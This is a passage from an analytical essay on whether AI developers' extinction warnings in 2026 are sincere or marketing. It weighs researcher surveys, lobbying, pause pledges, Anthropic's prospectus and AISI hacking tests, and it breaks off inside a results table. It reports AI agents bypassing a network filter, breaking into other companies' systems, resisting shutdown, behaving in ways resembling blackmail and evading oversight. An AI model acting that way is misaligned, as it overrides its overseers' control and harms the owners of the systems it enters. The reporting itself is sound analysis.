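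Others gave warnings over the next few days. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction at 70 per cent within three years if governments didn't regulate AI and companies didn't slow down together. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has put the chance at about 50 per cent without giving a date. We can't usefully average these figures with Hubinger's, because they cover different periods and Williams attached a condition.

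The warnings met plenty of resistance. A senior Pentagon official called them a doom loop, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon, whose post had by then drawn over 150 million views, hadn't told the public what to do. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalled an insider who was certain in 2023 that OpenAI was months away from AI that would rapidly improve itself. That man was presumably sincere too. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation, because Hubinger still worked at the company Coxon had left.

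Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because that industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. People who see AI risk as hype make the same argument, though Huang was talking about hacking. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in July he had dismissed the idea of extinction as "complete nonsense". Yet in May he had said that people who warned of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful, but that their predictions would backfire (Ma, 2026). Huang may have believed both that the cybersecurity industry was creating demand for its products and that people who feared extinction meant well, since the two views are compatible.

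A month before Coxon resigned, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word manifesto. He argued that the most common fears were overblown and that the biggest risk was one government or company gaining too much power over AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so this opinion suits his company.

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares. Coxon left two months short of that, giving up his shares as well as his salary. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could rise if his warning made AI sound more powerful. But he had just told millions of people that OpenAI was irresponsible, which is an unlikely way to raise the value of those shares. His resignation is good evidence that he believes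 what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs.

### What a warning costs the company

Warnings make poor marketing, as Alex Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology, because they can lead to pauses in AI development. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was hoping to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and a halt to new data centres. A company marketing itself to investors would not choose to have its head of alignment science announce, five weeks before a possible listing, that it had no plan for superintelligence.

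But a company could still gain from a warning that raises the risk of a government pause. Suppose the warning makes investors value the company 2 per cent more highly but adds a 5 per cent chance of a pause that would cut its value by 30 per cent. The average loss from a pause is then 1.5 per cent, so the company comes out ahead. If the warning instead adds a 10 per cent chance of a pause, the average loss is 3 per cent and the company is worse off.

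The strength of Kantrowitz's argument therefore depends on how likely governments were to act. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, an executive had little reason to expect that they would. By September 2026, the threat of government action was much more serious. His argument works well for the latest warnings but less well for the early ones, which critics cite just as often. It also doesn't rule out that the warnings were a failed attempt at marketing. Companies preparing to sell shares also have a legal reason to mention danger, because American rules require them to disclose serious risks to investors.

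Kantrowitz also says that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career. That weakens the costly signal, since Coxon may get back in fees and fame some of what he gave up in shares. But the career motive doesn't explain Hubinger and Marks nearly as well, because they criticized their employer and stayed. It also doesn't explain the more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers who, Nolan reports, signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down the automation of AI development. Very few of them will benefit personally from the publicity, though signing a letter with so many others takes less courage than resigning.

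### What other AI researchers think

Most AI researchers don't work for a frontier developer. If the fear existed only inside those companies, we would have more reason to suspect that it came from their finances or culture.

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that 77 per cent agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

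Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people could switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Those who knew less about AI safety theory tended to worry less. Only 21 per cent knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that a machine with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. Or perhaps people who find the arguments silly don't read them. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings and one ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading is too little to teach the subject properly, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

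His sample was also small, and he recruited most of its safety researchers through a fellowship he belonged to. The experts who cared most about the subject may have been the most likely to answer.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted the 3,718 answers by hand and reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 per cent named existential risk, in academia and industry alike. The most common worries were malicious use, at 11 per cent, and misuse, at 10 per cent. About 5 per cent named hype, more than named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named the alignment and control of AI, a category that overlaps with existential risk.

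This is the best survey evidence for critics who say that ordinary researchers have other concerns. But we can't infer much about a person's other beliefs from their greatest worry. Many drivers will say that traffic or the price of petrol bothers them most about driving, though they all know that cars kill people.

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, asks for probabilities instead. Its latest survey was published in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those invited by mistake. They put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at a median of 10 per cent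 and an average of 18. A year earlier the median had been 5 per cent.

Hubinger's "above ten per cent" is his estimate of the chance that everyone dies within ten years. The number is similar to the survey's, and Nolan compares it with an earlier round, but the survey question sets no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. Hubinger is a good deal more pessimistic than the typical respondent, though people outside Anthropic also believe in the danger he describes.

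Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to beat humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from organizations already worried about extinction.

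The best-known question doesn't include the assumption Dietterich disliked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 wording, which asks only about "future AI advances". His broader complaint is harder to answer. He doubts that many respondents analysed the risk carefully, and asking about extinction at all may lead people to give it a probability of a few per cent.

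Grace's defence of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* deals mainly with who took part. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the word "extinction". Respondents who had given little or no thought to superhuman machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent. That is strong evidence against the suspicion that campaigners filled the survey with their own opinions. It also supports Dietterich, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as people who had. Some of the first group may have written "5 per cent" to mean that extinction was unlikely but they didn't know.

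Researchers outside the frontier developers do seem less alarmed than those inside. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen better models, people who already expect explosive growth may apply for jobs at these companies, or researchers may come to expect it after they join.

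The AI Impacts respondents also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys asked different questions.

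### Sincere, useful and uncertain

Someone can believe that the speakers are afraid, that their fear sometimes helps their employers, and that nobody knows how large the danger is. Kantrowitz holds roughly this position, although he thinks the fear does the employers more harm than good. Phuong comes close to it when she asks viewers to be suspicious of her. So do some academics who criticize the industry. At SMC Spain's briefing, computer scientist Senén Barro said there was no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk, but that AI was now capable and autonomous enough to be a real cybersecurity concern.

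People who deny the danger can also be both self-interested and sincere. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist.

The middle position can be a way to avoid an argument by letting everyone be partly right, but it is more useful when it separates what we know well from what we don't. There is strong evidence that many of the people giving these warnings are sincere, including decades of writing, resignations, and warnings from researchers with no product to sell. The evidence for any particular probability of extinction is weak. Kantrowitz calls the figures guesswork and the risk "completely unquantifiable". If he is right, neither Hubinger, who puts the chance above ten per cent, nor LeCun, who puts it at zero, can know that his estimate is correct.

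## What the companies' conduct shows

We can learn little about a company from its employees' sincere fear, because its directors weigh a danger against revenue before they act on it. We can learn more from decisions in which the company would have had to give something up to take the danger seriously.

### What each view predicts

The table shows how frontier developers would probably behave if their warnings were only marketing, and if they meant them.

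| Conduct | Only marketing | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing models | Withhold a model briefly and publicly, then sell it | Withhold it even when that loses sales and wins no publicity |
| Laws | Praise regulation but fight actual bills, or back bills that hurt smaller rivals | Back bills that restrict the largest companies, including themselves |
| Safety promises | Drop them once they become expensive | Keep them at some cost |
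| Legal documents | Tone the warnings down when exaggeration could lead to a lawsuit | Repeat them at full strength |

Companies could do most of these things for other reasons. Managers who feared AI but thought their rivals more reckless would keep building and selling it, and an outsider couldn't tell them from managers who weren't afraid. The most useful cases are therefore those in which a company sacrificed something it valued.

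### Models held back

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version of the model. The company said people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Olson, in The Straits Times, treats OpenAI's nine-month delay as an early case of fear used as publicity, since the eventual release did no obvious harm. But the lack of harm doesn't show that the worry was insincere. A better reason for doubt is that the delay cost OpenAI very little. It had no commercial product until 2020, so it lost no sales, and the attention may have helped when it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Sincere concern and a wish for publicity could each explain a delay that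 cost so little. The warning was also about spam, so it isn't evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders believed AI could cause human extinction.

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Mythos in April 2026, because by then it had a large business and many customers who would have paid for its best model. But restricting access can also make a product more desirable, and the vetted companies that got access included Apple and Amazon. Olson points to the slick video that accompanied the announcement and to Anthropic's preparations to sell shares. She also concedes that outsiders could hardly judge the warning without access to the model.

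Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity tool of its own, and in September it let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Both companies probably thought that a program good at finding security flaws could do serious damage in the wrong hands. Altman may instead have been copying a sales trick he had seen work, but it would be odd to copy one he had just publicly called a trick. The restrictions fit sincere concern about hacking better than they fit marketing alone, though they don't establish whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed.

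### Laws for and against

Some critics, including the technology journalist Karl Bode, suspect regulatory capture. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode argues that executives want to frighten lawmakers into letting the companies write rules that would leave them free to pollute and invade privacy while burdening smaller and foreign competitors.

Altman's record in 2023 looks bad for a different reason. OpenAI was praising regulation in general after resisting the one major law that legislators were actually writing. In May Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models. In June *Time* reported that OpenAI had spent part of the previous year urging European officials not to class its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act.

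A 2024 California bill called SB 1047 was a clearer test. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and it would have made them liable if their failure to take reasonable care caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic objected to the first draft, got several of the changes it wanted, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it.

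Regulatory capture doesn't explain which companies supported the bill and which opposed it. A start-up with two million dollars could not have spent $100 million on training, so the bill would not have applied to it, and most of the large companies that were supposed to want such a law opposed it. OpenAI's record fits the marketing explanation. Its chief executive signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and a year later the company opposed one of the first bills written to prevent a catastrophe, though its managers may sincerely have preferred a national law. Anthropic's lukewarm support is some evidence of sincerity.

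The laws that passed require less. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI didn't and asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

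Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence that its concern about AI risk is sincere, because it already published a safety policy and the fines are tiny for a company of its size. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about a million dollars every eight minutes.

Political donations show a sharper division. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee that raised more than $100 million to oppose state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Anthropic could easily afford the donation, but it was supporting laws that would restrict its own conduct, at a time when the US president opposed such laws.

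OpenAI's position had changed by 9 September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the big companies' proposed system amounts to self-regulation. Congress could also write a national law that replaced stricter state laws. Until there is a bill for OpenAI to support or oppose, its call is the same kind of evidence as its general praise for regulation in 2023.

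### The pause pledge and the Pentagon

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more powerful models. It promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

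That exception will usually apply. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has kept its market lead for long. Anthropic will therefore rarely have to pause under a promise that applies only when it is comfortably ahead.

Anthropic's defence is that a company which stops alone merely hands the lead to someone less careful. Bode quotes a June 2026 post in which Anthropic said that slowing down would probably be good if everyone did it, but that otherwise "the least cautious actors" might catch up. Many people who fear AI accept this argument. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. The difference by 2026 was that its models were much more powerful and keeping the promise might soon have greatly harmed its business. This case fits the marketing prediction better than any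 other here.

In the same month, though, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War declared the company a national security risk. Nolan adds that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals court upheld the department's designation in September.

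By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic's engineers were in Washington arguing against an export control on the company's products. Anthropic later told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts.

This is the most expensive signal any of the companies has sent. A firm that used ethics only for publicity could have signed the Pentagon's terms and kept the work. Anthropic has shown that it will lose money over some principles, which makes it more plausible that it means what it says about others. But it kept its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are things people might do with AI, and loosened its pause pledge, which was about AI that people can't control.

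### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August it said that it had stopped training its newest models for release for a two-week period, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

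A second pause followed almost at once. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

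OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because people might misuse it, but it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. OpenAI announced its caution over GPT-2 and Anthropic made a video about Mythos, whereas the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. Companies do sometimes leak stories on purpose, but this one was poor advertising because customers learned from it that OpenAI couldn't get its next product to follow instructions.

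These decisions were also a bigger sacrifice than the GPT-2 delay. A company in a close race lost weeks of training and a planned release while its main rival was launching a new model. The losses were limited, since by late October thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was already waiting for OpenAI's 6.2 models.

OpenAI would probably not have paused if its managers had thought AI was harmless, so the pauses are strong evidence that they saw a real problem. But concern about expensive accidents is enough to explain the company's conduct that summer. Its agents had damaged another business and a senator had opened an inquiry. Any sensible manager would want to prevent a repetition, whether or not they believed AI could cause human extinction.

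### Asking everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on research into making AI follow human intentions, before it reached critical abilities, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

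An executive who asks the whole industry to slow down risks very little. He loses nothing if the others refuse, and if they agree, every company keeps its relative position. A company near the front may even gain if the slowdown stops competitors from catching up. But a sincere executive who believed that pausing alone was useless would make the same proposal, so the essay barely helps us choose between the two views. The use of outside evaluators is better evidence, because they could find something embarrassing and Anthropic can't be sure of controlling what they report.

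thezvi, who read Anthropic's later filing for investors closely, concludes that the company will not slow down on its own. Amodei sounded firmer on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he said, and promised to take as long as was needed to be confident that they were safe, whatever the business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces the statement, which has no exception for competitors. It sounds a good deal like the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, and people can now watch whether the company keeps it.

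The White House accord of 29 September is weaker evidence than any of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Nvidia's chief executive had called the idea of extinction nonsense and Meta's had called the common fears overblown, yet their companies signed the same document as Anthropic. Believers and sceptics were equally willing to sign, so we can't tell from a signature whether a company believes in the risk.

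### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document an American company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Those of SpaceX, which sold shares in June, filled 38 pages. Length, which most of the press coverage mentioned, is a poor guide to how serious the risks are. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 69,800 words to risks and Meta 15,600, but that Quantinuum, a quantum computing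 company, devoted 50,400. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a great many risks.

Anthropic made unusual disclosures to investors. It told them that AI models, including its own, had resisted being shut down and behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It said its models were getting better at evading oversight and that four of them had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, though it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them. It also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

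Before the filing, a writer at The State of AI had pointed out that Anthropic had faced unusually few consequences for talking about existential risk, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign their names to what they believed. This seems like a strong test of their sincerity, because American investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits something important, and the directors and banks involved can also be liable.

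However, the law mainly pushes companies to disclose more risks. Investors who lose money look for a danger that the company failed to mention, and hardly anybody sues because a company was too gloomy, so lawyers advise companies to list every risk they can think of. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may also ask a company to say more about its risks before they let a sale go ahead, so some of the wording may answer a regulator's question. Extinction would also leave nobody to bring a case. A prospectus that mentions extinction is still better evidence than a speech that does, but not by as much as the threat of a lawsuit suggests.

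Specific facts are harder to dismiss as legal caution than general warnings are. A lawyer can add "could pose existential risks" to any document about AI, but a company would take a legal risk if it falsely told investors that four of its models had broken into real systems.

Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had exaggerated or downplayed the danger. thezvi found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as routine engineering. In this reading, the company wanted a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, which is much more alarming than "could pose". If extinction talk attracted investors, the most important sales document in the company's history would have been the place to use it. Anthropic's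 relative quietness there counts against the simplest version of the view that AI risk is hype.

A subtler version of the hype argument fits the evidence better. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that AI harnesses "cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can be used "for ill as well as good", which is close to Serazio's argument that AI's danger is evidence of its power. In a report carried by Boston 25 News, the Associated Press judged that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential was in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. On 2 November Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Rijo notes that meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules, but an investor could just as easily read the warning as a forecast of rapid growth.

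According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. It told investors that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that those measures could put it behind competitors who don't take them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that safety might not keep up. The prospectus is much like what Seymour's sincere believers would write, since they build a dangerous machine to keep worse people from building it first.

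In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic explained at length how shareholders might lose money but said little about what everyone else might lose. He would like AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The law requires only the one for investors, so Anthropic's saying little about the public doesn't show indifference. But because a prospectus is written for investors, even a long and honest one is a poor substitute for an assessment of the danger.

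The listing may also make it harder for Anthropic to blame others for its decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. If the company breaks Amodei's promise to take as long as safety requires, the founders can't easily say that shareholders made them do it.

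### What other large companies disclose

If frightening people about AI were generally good for business, other companies that sell it should do the same. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the annual reports, websites and other public documents of 200 listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample included the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model did the first sorting and people checked its classifications.

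Thirty-two per cent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the 1,000 largest is 62 per cent. The companies that did mention risks mostly mentioned familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities or companies racing at the expense of safety, two of the risks that a panel of 272 experts had judged most severe.

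Even the companies that develop general-purpose AI followed this pattern. Only 15 per cent of them acknowledged the risk that AI might pursue aims its makers didn't intend, while 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination. The distraction hypothesis predicts the opposite, since it assumes that companies advertise the distant danger to hide the present one. The sample of 200 large companies can't include many such developers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very wide.

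Saeri and colleagues studied only listed companies and collected most of their documents early in 2026, so they left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies best known for warnings. The comparison therefore suggests that public alarm comes from a few unusual firms. One possible explanation is that their founders worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Another is that they needed to raise enormous sums from private investors, while Google and Microsoft could pay for AI out of existing profits. Anthropic's first few annual reports as a listed company will help to distinguish between these explanations, because a company that warned mainly to attract private money has less reason to keep warning once it is listed.

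### Has alarm paid?

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Investors had had more than three weeks to read about existential risk when the company sold its shares on 18 November. They paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 the company had expected, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. A critic could reasonably say that years of frightening people about AI don't seem to have hurt the company.

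Meanwhile, public opinion of AI has worsened. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 per cent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and that the figure among adults under 30 is 47 per cent. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent to 27. Anthropic also faces a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse it and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe, and its years of warnings will make it hard to argue that it didn't know of the danger.

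Both trends can be true, because most people who answer Gallup's questions don't pay Anthropic. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, and a finance director may buy software that other people dislike.

Neither trend shows that the warnings caused anything. Anthropic's models improved a great deal over the same period, and according to Yeni Şafak more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers who switch to each new model that quickly seem to be paying for what it can do. The public had other reasons to view AI less favourably, such as worry about job losses. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce employment over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent.

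Anyone who attributes Anthropic's good months to alarm would have to explain its bad months the same way. Its quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 145 to about 45 per cent in the third quarter, which ended in the month of its employees' most alarming statements. Estimates of its value dropped from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. thezvi instead attributes the slower growth to users disliking several of Anthropic's models that summer and being impressed by OpenAI's.

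Amodei has described a commercial reason for caution that doesn't depend on fear. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told *Fortune* that year that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank that buys Claude because it seems less likely to leak customers' data is paying for a safer product. Companies that sell safe products do gain when people fear unsafe ones, but a bank can worry about leaks without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

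Since November, Anthropic's share price has given researchers their first frequent public measure of what investors think of the company. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at just over $97, while American share indexes were hitting seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Economists could record how the price moves, compared with other technology shares, in the hours after each new warning from the company. A regular rise would be the first direct evidence for the claim that alarm attracts investors. If the price regularly fell, critics who call the warnings a sales pitch would have to explain why the company keeps issuing them.

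### How much a company's warning is worth

Someone who suspects a company of mixed motives still has to decide how to respond to its warning. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers helps.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and a company then warns her about it. She thinks the company would give this warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings bring publicity. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the company warns her in 90 of those. It is not real in the other 900, and the company warns her in 540 of those. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 630 cases where she hears a warning, so the warning raises her estimate from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

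Now suppose the warning comes from an independent scientist who speaks up less often, 50 per cent of the time when a danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 situations, a listener would hear 50 justified warnings and 90 false alarms. The danger is real in 50 of those 140 cases, so a warning should raise her estimate to about 36 per cent. The scientist is more likely than the company to miss a real danger, but his warning is much stronger evidence because he rarely warns when there is no danger.

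A self-interested warning is therefore weak evidence for the danger, but many people treat it as evidence against the danger. Even if a company would warn just as often when there was no danger, like the roofer who says "rot" at every house, its warning would leave her estimate at 10 per cent rather than lower it.

Her estimate should fall below 10 per cent only if the company is more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. A company that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet about the danger for fear of lawsuits, as the tobacco companies did, and warn instead about dangers it knew were imaginary. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't behaved like that. When their models began breaking into other people's computers, both companies disclosed it, and Anthropic included it in the document it was using to sell its shares.

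## Whether the systems can do what is claimed

A company's warning is weak evidence of what AI systems can do. Results from people who don't sell the systems are better evidence, and government testers, non-profits and university researchers have published many. Some of these results would surprise a critic who last tried a chatbot in 2023, while others suggest that the companies exaggerate.

The results also help separate reasonable doubt from capability denial, the refusal to accept what tests have shown. In April 2026 a critic could correctly say that no public test had shown an AI model breaking into a hardened network (one with strong security settings). In December British officials published a test in which two models did so. Anyone who still makes that claim has to find fault with the test.

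### Things AI would never do

Some public claims about AI's limits were specific enough for anyone to check. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model could not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought even "GPT-5000" would fail. Within a year OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was correctly answering that the object would move.

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts, with a co-author who worked in AI, wrote in the *New York Times* that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". They said a program might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers asked ChatGPT what the sentence meant and reported that it gave the right meaning, that there is no point in talking to John.

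LeCun and Chomsky each used his own theory of how minds work to predict what the software would get wrong, but these theories were poor guides to how it performed.

A third prediction, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has held up better. In spring 2025, people claimed on social media that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take a person over an hour. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus replied that this didn't pass the "circle the r's in Strawberry" sniff test, a reference to chatbots' trouble with spelling. Later evidence about messy work mostly supports his doubt, though spelling was a bad reason for it, since a model can misspell words and still write good software.

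Several writers have accused academics or the political left of denial. The technology journalist Casey Newton, in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024), divided commentators into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and useless, and said the second group offered false reassurance. Marcus, whom Newton had put in the second group, replied that he had warned about the dangers of AI for years. He thinks AI is dangerous partly because it is unreliable, a view that fits neither of Newton's groups. Dan Kagan-Kans, in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), argued more broadly that left-wing writers and scholars keep repeating that chatbots only predict the next word, and so have little to say about a technology that could transform work.

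Kagan-Kans is right that we can infer very little about what a system can do from the claim that "it only predicts the next word." But critics such as Green object mainly to the industry's power, so they could accept every test result below and still object.

### Breaking into a pretend company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking ability on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. The first, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The second, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with those for a third, harder range, "Zero Energy".

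| Range | Model | Published | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none |
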